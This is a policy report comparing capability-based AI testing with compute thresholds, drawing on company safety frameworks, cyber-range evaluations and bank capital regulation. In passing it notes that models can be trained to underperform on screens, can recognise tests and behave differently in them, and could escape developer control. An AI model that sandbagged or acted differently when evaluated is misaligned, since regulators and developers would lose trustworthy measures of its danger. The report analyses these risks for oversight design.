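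Suppose developers release 1,000 new models a year, not counting trivial modifications, and 20 of them are dangerously good at hacking. The screen takes 5 hours of expert time per model, and the full evaluation takes 1,000 hours. Giving every model the full evaluation would take a million hours. With a screen, the regulator can choose the score that triggers the full evaluation. A lower threshold catches more of the dangerous models but also more harmless ones.

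| Score that triggers a full evaluation | Share of dangerous models flagged | Share of harmless models flagged | Dangerous models missed | False alarms | Full evaluations | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 1% | 6 | 10 | 24 | 29,000 |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 2 | 49 | 67 | 72,000 |
| Low | 95% | 10% | 1 | 98 | 117 | 122,000 |

The medium setting saves 93 per cent of the work and still finds 18 of the 20 dangerous models. But nearly three-quarters of the models it flags are harmless, because harmless models are far more common. A flag should therefore lead only to more testing. If it also delayed the release by months or appeared in a public register, it would needlessly harm 49 developers of harmless models a year.

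Even 67 full evaluations would be a lot for CAISI, which had completed a little over 40 evaluations of unreleased models in total by May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

The choice between the low and medium settings depends on how much harm a missed model could do. The low setting requires 50 more full evaluations for each additional dangerous model it catches, which costs $10 million at $200 an hour. That money would be well spent if the model had more than a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion in damage and the evaluation would have prevented it. A model that could take down a power grid would easily meet that threshold, which suggests that the screen should be set to flag more models.

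The table is optimistic partly because it treats the full evaluation as perfect. If the evaluation also missed a tenth of the dangerous models it examined, the medium setting would find about 16 of the 20. The evaluation never examines the models that the screen misses, so the errors of the two stages add up.

The table also covers only accidental misses. A developer who wants to avoid scrutiny can train a model to do badly on a short public test. If 3 of the 20 dangerous models came from such developers, the medium setting would miss those 3 and about 2 of the other 17, or about 5 in all.

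Fully evaluating a random sample of unflagged models would deter cheating if the penalties were high, but it wouldn't reveal much about how many dangerous models the screen misses. If the regulator fully evaluated 19 of the 933 models left unflagged at the medium setting and found none dangerous, up to about 15 per cent of the rest could still be dangerous. A better check is to run the screen on models already known to be dangerous and count how many it flags. The regulator can also fully evaluate every model above a compute threshold regardless of its score, since compute is harder to disguise than ability, so that only smaller models depend on the screen.

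The workload will grow as hacking ability spreads. If 200 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, the medium setting would flag 180 of them and 40 harmless ones, so the regulator would need 220 full evaluations a year. Many of those models would be similar to ones it had already examined, and it would be hard to evaluate them all without the lighter treatment that the EU's Code gives to such models.

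### Dangers other than hacking

A hacking test is unlikely to reveal that a model can help someone make a nerve agent. It will still catch some models that are dangerous in chemistry or biology, because general-purpose models that are good at one difficult thing tend to be good at others. But it will miss specialised models such as MegaSyn, the drug-design tool that produced toxic molecules but could not hack. Rosen and O'Brien's colleague Theo Bearman wants the definition of a covered model to include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, along with the ability to automate AI research.

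Warner's bill is better in this respect, but every added danger needs its own screen, and each screen adds false alarms. If five independent screens each flagged 5 per cent of harmless models, 23 per cent of harmless models would fail at least one, or about 220 models instead of 49 in the example above. The regulator could limit the extra work by following up only on the danger that a model was flagged for. For example, biologists would examine a model flagged by the biology screen, and nobody would need to repeat the hacking tests.

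Both systems also leave out models that stay inside the company. O'Brien points out that developers use their most capable models internally first, sometimes for a long time, and may never release some of them. The order's 30 days and the bill's 21 are both counted back from release, so neither period would begin for a model that is never released. Yet someone could still steal such a model, or it could escape its developer's control. A regulator could instead start the period at the first substantial internal use, although that would still be too late for precautions during training.

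## AI companies' own rules and the cost of measuring capability

The leading AI companies began adopting capability thresholds nearly three years before Executive Order 14409. At first, they used compute to decide how often to test their models. Anthropic and Google have since dropped fixed compute intervals, so capability now largely determines both when and how much they test. The companies' experience gives some idea of what a capability-based rule costs and how reliable its results are.

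### Testing at every fourfold rise

Anthropic (2023) published the first of these policies. It promised to test for dangerous abilities whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published three months later, called for tests as often as needed to catch any significant change, including whenever effective compute more than doubled and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. In May 2024, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* set a looser target of one test for every sixfold increase in effective compute and one for every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

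Effective compute, as Anthropic defined it, is roughly the computation a model would have needed if nobody had improved the methods of training. A developer can estimate it from a scaling law. It first trains several models of different sizes with the same old method and measures their loss on the same test text. The results should lie close to a curve, whose constants A and k the developer works out from the data:

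loss = A × compute^(−k)

The developer then measures the new model's loss and calculates how much compute the old method would have needed to match it:

effective compute = (A ÷ loss)^(1/k)

Suppose that with the old method, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 10 per cent, and that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP has a loss of 2.0. A new model uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP and better methods, and its loss is 1.8. The old method would have needed 10^26 FLOP to reach that loss, so effective compute has grown tenfold. Extra computation accounts for a factor of two and better methods for a factor of five. Anthropic's rule would have required one test during this training run, when effective compute had grown fourfold, and OpenAI's would have required three.

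These estimates are sensitive to small errors. In this example, measuring the loss 1 per cent too low would raise the estimated effective compute by about 25 per cent. Companies can also choose different test texts and old methods for comparison, so a fourfold rise at Anthropic may not equal a fourfold rise at Google. Loss on ordinary text can also miss later gains from reinforcement learning, like those of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which is partly why Anthropic and Google needed their three-month rules.

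Elapsed time may have mattered more than compute. Anthropic's current policy gives an example of a normal year's progress in which compute triples and algorithms improve threefold, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, the original rules would have worked as follows.

| Company | Rise in effective compute that required a test | Time this would take | Calendar rule |
|---|---|---|---|
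| OpenAI | Twofold | 3.8 months | None |
| Anthropic | Fourfold | 7.6 months | Three months |
| Google DeepMind | Sixfold | 9.8 months | Three months of fine-tuning progress |

Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided triggering the warning could use four times as much effective compute by its next test and still need 50 per cent more to become dangerous. Google also wanted a sixfold margin, but it planned to test only after each sixfold increase in effective compute, so in the worst case it would have had no margin left by the next test.

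### Why the companies changed the intervals

In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened its calendar interval from three months to six but kept the fourfold rule. According to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the three-month deadline had made teams prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. Requiring more tests can therefore lower their quality if the same few people have to run them all.

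Anthropic also dropped the sixfold buffer because evaluation science was too immature to show how large the buffer should be, and promised informal estimates of future improvement instead. But uncertainty about the right size of a safety margin is usually a reason to make it larger. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend margins wide enough to allow for errors in estimating risk.

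Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and its riskiest internal ones. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any it has already analysed. It must do the same within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. None of these deadlines depends on compute.

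Google's current rules also depend on capability. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), each new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first external release, though low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, may be exempt. Google checks later versions more lightly, looking at their origin, size and scores on general benchmarks. A later version gets another full assessment only if it has materially improved and the improvement could undermine the case that it is safe.

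OpenAI replaced its beta framework in April 2025. The company notes in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, that its Preparedness Framework does not depend on the compute thresholds in any law.

These changes make testing more relevant, but a company that waits for a significant rise in capability still needs to know when to check for one. Google runs light checks on various versions during development. *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template from the evaluation organisation METR, includes a role for compute, as developers that adopt it use scaling laws to forecast how much training compute would take their models past a worrying score. Developers can sensibly use compute in this way to decide when to test, even if it is a poor guide to how thorough the test should be.

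### From a quick test to tests of safeguards

Companies usually start with cheap tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy gives the example of a multiple-choice test, with more thorough evaluation only for models that do well on it. A model that knows little about viruses is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, so a low score can be enough to end testing for that risk within an afternoon.

If the quick test doesn't rule out a danger, the company has to work harder to find out what the model can do. OpenAI promised in its beta framework to test versions fine-tuned for the relevant kind of misuse, with no safeguards and the best prompts it could write.

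The next step is to test whether the model helps people. OpenAI's beta sketches a trial in which trained biologists write instructions for producing a dangerous agent. Some have only a search engine, while others also have the model, and the difference between their results shows how much the model adds. A second trial does the same with undergraduates, because a model that helps beginners is more dangerous than one that helps only experts.

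Once a company accepts that a model has a dangerous ability, it has to find out whether its safeguards keep that ability from people who would misuse it. In 2023 Anthropic expected this to take "at least many dozens of hours" of work by world-class experts for each subject. The experts had to attack the model as customers would receive it, with its refusal training and misuse filters in place. For models that reach its critical levels, Google requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google also considers how widely it will release the model, so deployment reach matters at this stage. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* explains why this work has grown. Until then, the limitations of its models had given the company confidence that releasing them was safe.

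Biological risk can be hard to judge once a model passes the easy tests. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large trial in a wet laboratory, where people handle real biological materials. The results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

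In such cases, Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards without waiting for certainty. This is sensible whenever safeguards cost less than finding out whether the model needs them. A regulator could likewise let a developer either show that its model lacks a dangerous ability or treat the model as if it had that ability and prove its safeguards work.

### Two simulated networks

The best public figures on the cost of testing an advanced model come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. One, The Last Ones, simulates the network of a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, from finding out what is on the network to taking it over, and AISI estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it.

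In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10.

AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

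The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The results therefore show what the models can do, but not what an ordinary customer could get them to do or how they would perform against an alert security team.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*. These prices are also evidence about the danger, because almost anyone who had the model without its safeguards could afford to repeat the attack at $168, while only governments and rich criminal groups could if each run cost $1 million.

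### What testing costs apart from computing

Twelve runs at the median price cost about $2,000, but experts spent five months building the range. Expert labour is probably the main cost of testing for severe dangers. The table gives rough estimates for one danger, assuming rates of $200 an hour for experts and $50 an hour for trial participants. Only the price per run and the five months are published figures.

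| Work | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model on a finished cyber range | 12 runs at $168 | $2,000 |
| Testing safeguards in one subject | 60 expert hours | $12,000 |
| Comparing beginners with and without the model | 128 people for 40 hours each | $256,000 |
| Building a new range | Five experts for five months | $800,000 |

The formula used to size drug trials also gives the number of participants needed here. If 10 per cent of beginners would succeed at a task without the model, a trial needs about 64 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 30 per cent with it. Detecting a rise to 20 per cent would take more than three times as many.

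The total is about $1.1 million, which is 1.5 per cent of the roughly $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but about a fifth of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek estimated for training V3. Testing two models with the same suspected ability takes the same work, however much compute each used. A rule that bases required testing on capability will therefore cost efficient developers the most relative to what they spend on training.

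Sharing tests would remove much of that burden. If a government built the range and used it on 20 models, the construction cost would fall to $40,000 per model. The results would also be easier to compare than if every company had built its own range. Sharing works better for a cyber range than for a trial with human participants, which has to be rerun for each new model.

### More tests or harder ones

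A more capable model doesn't necessarily need more runs of the same test. After 12 successes in 12 runs, AISI could be 95 per cent confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate under those conditions was above 78 per cent. A hundred more runs would narrow the range but would hardly change what anyone should do about the model.

Repeating a test matters more when a model succeeds only sometimes. One version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the other in 6, but chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time if the two were equally good. It would take about 44 attempts with each version to reliably tell a 30 per cent success rate from a 60 per cent one. Even ten failures in a row would be compatible with a success rate as high as 26 per cent.

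Even a 30 per cent success rate can be dangerous, because an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Defenders might notice the early attempts and block the rest, but an attacker can also spread the attempts across ten different companies.

Scores also depend on how much computation testers allow, as R1's results in mathematics showed. On The Last Ones, AISI tracked how many steps models had completed as they used up to 100 million tokens. Tracking progress this way is more useful than reporting a single score because it shows whether the model was still advancing when its budget ran out. If it was, the result shows only what the model can do with that budget.

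For any one danger, the effort needed to measure capability rises as a model approaches the dangerous level and falls once the model is clearly beyond it. A weak model fails the quick test and a very strong one passes the hard test every time, so only models in between need repeated runs and human trials. Once a model is past the dangerous level, the effort should shift to safeguards. That effort may keep growing, because more valuable abilities attract more determined attackers. More capable models may also be dangerous in more areas, each of which needs its own tests.

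Harder tests are expensive partly because they don't stay hard for long. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected its new test to hold "for a lot longer". Instead, models went from the first success on a weakly defended network to reliable success on a hardened one in eight months. When the best models all get full marks, a test can't show which is better or how fast they are improving, but it can still show which smaller or open-weight models have caught up. Zero Energy clearly separated GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors, and it could do the same for models from other developers.

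### How reliable the scores are

The most serious error is to conclude that a model lacks an ability that the testers failed to bring out. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic tried to prevent this by assessing what a model could do after further work that cost less than 1 per cent as much as its training. In effect, the budget for bringing out abilities was proportional to training compute. That budget would have been too small for DeepSeek's V3. The reinforcement learning that turned its base model into R1-Zero cost nearly 4 per cent as much as V3's training.

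The amount also has little to do with the threat. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 1 per cent would be about $7,000 for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and $7 million for one trained with 10^27, but a criminal group has the same budget whichever model it steals or downloads. Anthropic dropped the percentage in 2024 and promised to match the effort it expected from potential adversaries. That is a better rule, although the company has to estimate how much an adversary would spend. For open-weight models, the estimate should include fine-tuning by anyone who downloads them.

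Models can also recognise some tests and behave differently in them.

Developers and regulators have no common method for many of these measurements. Raman and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk and recommend comparing each model with a suitable baseline, such as what people could do without it. The choice of baseline can change the result, because a model may add a lot compared with a search engine but little compared with a rival model that is already public. Tests for some dangers are still under development. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists several such dangers, including models that copy themselves and nuclear and radiological threats.

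Testing a single model can't determine whether it has reached certain capability levels. For example, a model reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress, so that effective compute grows 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold. The company revised this definition in April and July 2026 and concedes that it has "proven difficult to operationalize".

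In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a document about its newest model, dated a day earlier, had concluded that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, since the document concerns a single model and the statement to investors concerns the company's overall progress. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

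The distinction between the model and the company affects independent review. Anthropic's proposed legislation would require an independent evaluator, but its own policy requires outside review only when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for it, or when a risk report omits information outside researchers would need and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the automated-research threshold. A threshold met because of future models might not satisfy the second condition. When outside review is required, the reviewers must assess the company's report, but the policy doesn't require them to test the model.

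*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research organisation GovAI, welcomes the risk reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. If a company measures its own model's capability and a high result brings stricter duties, it has a reason to prefer a low one. Banks have the same conflict of interest when regulators let them calculate risk with their own models.

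## Bank capital rules, stress tests and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Since 1988, bank regulators have tried basing capital requirements on standard risk weights, banks' own risk models and a crude measure of total assets, and have found flaws in each. They now combine several of these and add a surcharge for banks whose failure would spread through the financial system.

All of these rules set how much capital a bank needs. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders, so the bank never has to pay it back. A bank with $100 of loans, $92 of deposits and $8 of capital can lose $8 on its loans and still repay every depositor. Shareholders usually prefer less capital, because they can then earn a similar profit on less of their own money. A bank therefore gains from looking safe enough to need less capital.

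### Basel I, II and III

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agreed its first international standard, Basel I, in 1988. It required banks to hold capital of at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets, calculated by multiplying the value of each asset by a factor for its risk. The factor was 0 per cent for most rich countries' government bonds, 50 per cent for home mortgages and 100 per cent for loans to companies. A $100,000 mortgage therefore needed $4,000 of capital, and a company loan of the same size needed $8,000.

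The same factor applied to every company. A loan to a struggling retailer needed no more capital than a loan to a profitable water company, and the retailer paid more interest, so banks had a reason to prefer the retailer. Basel II, agreed in 2004, let large banks use their own models, if their supervisors approved, to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. A formula then turned the estimate into a capital requirement.

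After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, Basel III added a leverage ratio, which requires capital of at least 3 per cent of total assets and similar commitments, with no adjustment for risk. It also added surcharges for the most important banks. A 2017 revision limited how much a bank could gain from using its own models by requiring its risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5 per cent of what the standard weights would give.

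A summary published by the BIS, which hosts the committee, explains why banks' models needed limits. The models should be more accurate than standard weights, but banks have an incentive to make the weights as small as possible. Some loans also default too rarely to model reliably. If a bank has lent to 200 large companies and none has defaulted, the true default rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, according to the rule of three used in drug trials. AI developers have the same difficulty with catastrophes, because they have almost no data on them.

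### One bank under each rule

Imagine a bank with $100 billion of assets. Its own model rates mortgages and company loans as much safer than the standard weights do.

| Asset | Amount | Standard weight | Weight from the bank's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | $40 billion | 0% | 0% |
| Mortgages | $30 billion | 50% | 15% |
| Company loans | $30 billion | 100% | 50% |
| Risk-weighted total | | $45 billion | $19.5 billion |

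If we leave out extra buffers and treat all capital as alike, the four calculations are:

- standard weights: 8% × $45 billion = $3.6 billion
- the bank's own model: 8% × $19.5 billion = $1.56 billion
- the floor: 8% × 72.5% × $45 billion = $2.61 billion
- the leverage ratio: 3% × $100 billion = $3 billion

A bank that uses its own model has to meet the last three requirements, so it needs $3 billion in capital. Without the floor and the leverage ratio, it would need about half as much.

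Now suppose the bank sells $30 billion of its government bonds and lends the money to companies.

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weights | $3.60 billion | $6.00 billion |
| Own model | $1.56 billion | $2.76 billion |
| Floor | $2.61 billion | $4.35 billion |
| Leverage ratio | $3.00 billion | $3.00 billion |
| Needed by a bank using its own model | $3.00 billion | $4.35 billion |

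The leverage requirement stays the same although the bank is now much riskier. The floor raises the bank's requirement to $4.35 billion, which is more than its own model would have set but well below the $6 billion under the standard weights. A regulator that combines the rules limits how much a bank can gain from the weakness of any one of them.

### How German banks lowered their measured risk

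The way Germany introduced Basel II in 2007 let economists check whether banks were estimating risk honestly. Banks could choose between their own models and the standard weights. The economists explain in a summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, that a bank that chose models could not switch all its loans at once, because the supervisor certified the models one portfolio at a time. The capital for only some of a bank's loans could therefore depend on its own estimates. Germany's central bank supplied data on individual loans.

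Behn, Haselmann and Vig, in *The limits of model-based regulation*, a 2014 working paper, found that the banks' estimates of the chance of default were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, so a loan rated at 1 per cent might really have a 1.5 or 2 per cent chance of default. Loans made under the model-based rules defaulted more often than those made under the standard rules, yet banks had to hold less capital against them. Banks also charged higher interest on the model-based loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk and left it out of the figures they gave the regulator.

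Under the Basel II formula, with typical assumptions, a company loan had a risk weight of about 115 per cent if its chance of default was 2 per cent, and about 92 per cent if the chance was 1 per cent. A bank that wrongly reported a 1 per cent chance instead of 2 per cent therefore needed a fifth less capital for the loan.

Even models built in good faith might have predicted too few defaults, because Germany went into a deep recession soon after the reform. But a recession wouldn't explain Behn and colleagues' finding, in the version they published in 2022, that banks underreported risk more when they had more to gain from it. They also found that the reform helped large banks at the expense of smaller ones. Developing a model has high fixed costs, so small banks were more likely to stay with the standard weights.

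Supervisors had approved all of these models. Approving a method evidently does not guarantee honest results, because the bank still makes many small choices about data and assumptions, each of which can be defensible even if nearly all of them lower the estimate.

### The case for a crude ratio, and the reply

Two Bank of England officials, Haldane and Madouros (2012), argued in *The dog and the frisbee* that regulators had responded to complicated risks with rules that were too complicated. They pointed out that a dog can catch a frisbee without solving equations for wind and spin, because it only has to run so that its angle of view to the frisbee stays roughly constant. They concluded that "less may be more" in financial regulation.

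The argument for simple rules is partly statistical. A model with thousands of estimated numbers can fit the past closely, but banking crises are rare, so much of what it fits is chance. A rule with one or two numbers fits the past less well but may predict the next crisis better. Haldane and Madouros found that, among about 100 large banks just before the financial crisis, the plain ratio of capital to assets distinguished the banks that later failed from the survivors better than the risk-weighted ratio did. A simple rule also gives a bank fewer assumptions to adjust, and outsiders can check compliance from the published accounts.

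The usual reply is that a crude ratio rewards a bank for taking more risk with each dollar of assets. In the example above, the leverage ratio set the bank's requirement at $3 billion, $0.39 billion more than the floor. Each dollar moved from government bonds to company loans raises the floor by 5.8 cents. The bank could therefore move about $6.7 billion into riskier loans and earn more interest without needing more capital.

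This had become a practical problem in the United States, where the largest banks needed a leverage ratio of at least 5 per cent. *Final rule to modify the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio standards* (Aiken, Hewko and colleagues, 2025), a memo by Federal Reserve staff, explains that the ratio had often become the requirement that mattered most, rather than a backstop. The staff worried that banks would do less low-risk, low-profit business, such as trading in government bonds.

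In November 2025 the Fed and two other agencies therefore replaced the fixed 2 per cent buffer on top of the 3 per cent minimum with a buffer equal to half of each bank's surcharge under the international method. The change took effect in April 2026 and lowered the largest banking groups' capital requirements by $13 billion, or less than 2 per cent. The requirements for their deposit-taking subsidiaries fell by about $219 billion, but the groups must keep almost all of that capital within the company. Critics said the change would make the banking system less safe.

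Aiken and colleagues concede that banks could use the new freedom to take risks that the weights don't fully capture, and note that securities with a weight of zero "may not be entirely risk-free". The weight reflects the chance that the borrower fails to pay, and the American government is very unlikely to do that. But if a bank buys a ten-year bond paying 1.5 per cent and market rates then rise to 4.5 per cent, the bond loses about 24 per cent of its market value. If all $40 billion of the imaginary bank's bonds were like this, it would lose about $9.5 billion, more than three times its capital. It would still get its money back if it held the bonds for ten years, but withdrawals by depositors might force it to sell them at a loss before then.

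### Surcharges for banks whose failure would spread

The surcharge depends on how much harm a bank's failure would do to others. The international method scores a bank on its size, links with other financial firms, activity in other countries, complexity, and how hard it would be for other banks to take over its services. The United States also uses a second method, which replaces the last of these with the bank's reliance on short-term borrowing from financial markets. American banks must meet the higher surcharge.

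Banks have found that they can lower these scores too, by shrinking some activities in December and expanding them again in January. This works because many of the measurements refer to the last day of the year. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would instead use averages of daily or monthly figures for some of the measurements. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses a six-month average to count users.

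The Fed has also proposed that the surcharge rise in steps of a tenth of a percentage point, instead of the current half point. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets that just crosses a threshold would then need $1 billion more capital, rather than $5 billion. This would greatly weaken the incentive to stay just below a threshold, but not remove it.

### How Silicon Valley Bank outgrew its supervision

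Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits mainly from technology and life-science companies. Its supervisors decided how closely to examine it largely by its size, but the bank grew faster than they adapted their examinations.

After the financial crisis, Congress ordered stricter standards for American banking groups with at least $50 billion of assets, including stress tests. A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical recession and whether it would have enough capital left. The Fed makes this estimate with its own models in a supervisory stress test, while the bank makes it in a company-run test.

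A 2018 law raised the general threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion. The Fed could still apply some standards to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion, and in 2019 it set out four categories of requirements. SVB later entered the lowest category. The Fed stress-tested banks in that category every two years instead of every year, and they no longer had to run their own stress tests. Supporters of the law argued that banks below $250 billion posed less danger to the financial system.

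SVB grew from $71 billion of assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review of the failure, the bank moved into the Fed's group for large banks in February 2021, and its supervisory team grew from about 8 people to 20. But the new standards had long transition periods, so SVB's first supervisory stress test was not due until 2024. The Federal Reserve calculated that under the old rules, the bank would have had its first test in 2020 and another each year after that, which makes three before it failed.

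SVB had put much of its new money into long-term bonds when interest rates were very low. Rates rose sharply in 2022, the bonds lost value, and technology companies began to withdraw their deposits. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities, was taking an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and its managers expected to lose over $100 billion more the day after, together about 85 per cent of its deposits. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

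Between 2019 and 2021, SVB's assets tripled and its supervisory team grew two and a half times, more than the 1.7 times that the square-root rule from drug trials would have required. These figures don't suggest that the Fed used too weak a formula. But the larger team arrived after much of the growth and needed time to make its first assessments. Even then, the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* records that SVB received fewer examination resources than other large banks because it was in the lowest category.

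Supervisors also had 31 open findings against SVB when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. The good ratings SVB had received as a smaller bank made its new supervisory team reluctant to downgrade it. Officials spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required improvements, but the bank failed before they delivered it. More examination would have achieved little here unless someone acted on the results.

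SVB's managers, meanwhile, made the bank's risks look smaller. The bank had exceeded its own limits for interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, and in April 2022 it responded by changing its assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits in the bank. It also repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive a wave of withdrawals, and switched to less cautious assumptions for those too. SVB's managers faced the same temptation to understate risk as the banks that Behn and colleagues studied, although SVB did not use Basel II's internal models to set its capital.

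### Whether a stress test would have caught the problem

The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from the review blame the bank's board and managers first, and then the supervisors, who underestimated its weaknesses and were slow to make it fix the ones they found. The Fed also blames its own easing of standards after the 2018 law and a shift towards less assertive supervision. It says stricter requirements would probably have made the bank more resilient but "may not have prevented the firm's failure".

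That caution is reasonable. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* (2023) points out that the Fed's severe scenario for 2022 assumed that interest rates on government bonds would fall. Bonds gain value when rates fall, so a test under that scenario could have made SVB's largest weakness look like a strength. The Virginia Bankers Association, an industry group, also doubts that the tests would have caught the problem, because they focus on general economic downturns.

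The other abandoned requirements might not have been enough either. One would have made SVB count losses on some bonds it had not yet sold, which would have cut its main capital ratio at the end of 2022 from 12.1 to 10.4 per cent, still comfortably above the 7 per cent it needed. The bank's larger losses, on bonds it planned to keep until they matured, would not have counted. Another requirement would have made the bank hold about $14 billion more in assets it could sell quickly, by the Fed's estimate for February 2023, but customers were withdrawing, or about to withdraw, ten times that amount.

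The old rules would, however, have made SVB run its own stress tests with scenarios suited to its business. A bank full of long-term bonds should test what happens when rates rise. This is the most convincing part of the Fed's case against the easing, because a tailored test could have revealed the danger years earlier, when the bank still had time to sell bonds or buy protection. But the test would have helped only if managers had run it honestly, and the same managers later changed inconvenient assumptions.

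The American Action Forum, a think tank, disputes the Fed's emphasis on the 2018 reforms and puts more weight on inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate rises. Those rises started Silicon Valley Bank's trouble, but they affected every bank and most survived, so they can't explain why this one was so badly prepared.

### The rules since then

The Fed has since changed its stress tests, mainly in response to banks' complaints that the models were secret and the results volatile. In October 2025 it proposed to publish its models and scenarios for comment before using them. In February 2026 it froze the tests' capital requirements until 2027 so that it could consider the comments. The board approved the changes by 6 votes to 1 on 30 September (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will invite comments every year and average each bank's results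 over two years.

A bank that knows the Fed's model can buy assets on which the model predicts small losses, whether or not the real losses would be small. But openness also lets more people look for gaps, and somebody outside the Fed might have objected to a set of scenarios in which rates only fell. The two-year average will make the requirements steadier but delay the full effect of a bad result. If a bank's test results implied a buffer of 3 per cent one year and 5 per cent the next, it would need only 4 per cent.

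The proposals of March 2026 go further and address two of the problems described above. The United States would stop using banks' own models for credit risk, the kind that Behn and colleagues studied. The largest American banks now calculate their requirement with both their own models and standard weights, and must meet the higher result. Under the proposals, they would need only one calculation, with more detailed standard weights. For example, the weight for a mortgage would depend on the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Banks could still use models for trading losses, with a standard method as a fallback.

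Banks with between $100 billion and $700 billion of assets would also have to count in their capital most unrealised gains and losses on the bonds they might sell. The change would take five years to phase in, and SVB tripled in size and collapsed in less time than that.

The agencies expect these proposals, which are not yet final, to reduce the total capital in the banking system modestly. Schroeder (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a vote by the end of the year. The EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported that the Fed is also working on a plan to update its fixed-dollar thresholds every five years, because growth and inflation push banks over them even when their relative size and risk haven't changed. Such a simple index would not work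 for compute thresholds, because cheaper chips are a reason to raise them and better algorithms are a reason to lower them.

### What carries over to AI testing

Training compute is the closest thing in AI to the total assets in a bank's leverage ratio. Both measure size and are fairly easy to calculate from company records, but they don't account for how risky the assets are or how capable the model is. Just as a leverage ratio encourages banks to take more risk per dollar of assets, a compute threshold encourages developers to get more capability from each operation. Developers want efficient training anyway, so the threshold probably changes their behaviour less than the leverage ratio changes a bank's. A highly capable model can still fall below the threshold, as DeepSeek's R1 did.

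Capability scores are more like modelled risk, because they measure the danger more directly but often come from the company itself. Underreporting is harder for AI regulators to catch than for bank supervisors. Companies default every year, so economists could compare German banks' estimates with actual defaults, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes against which to check a developer's estimate of the chance of one. An outsider can only repeat the tests and see whether the model scores higher than its developer reported.

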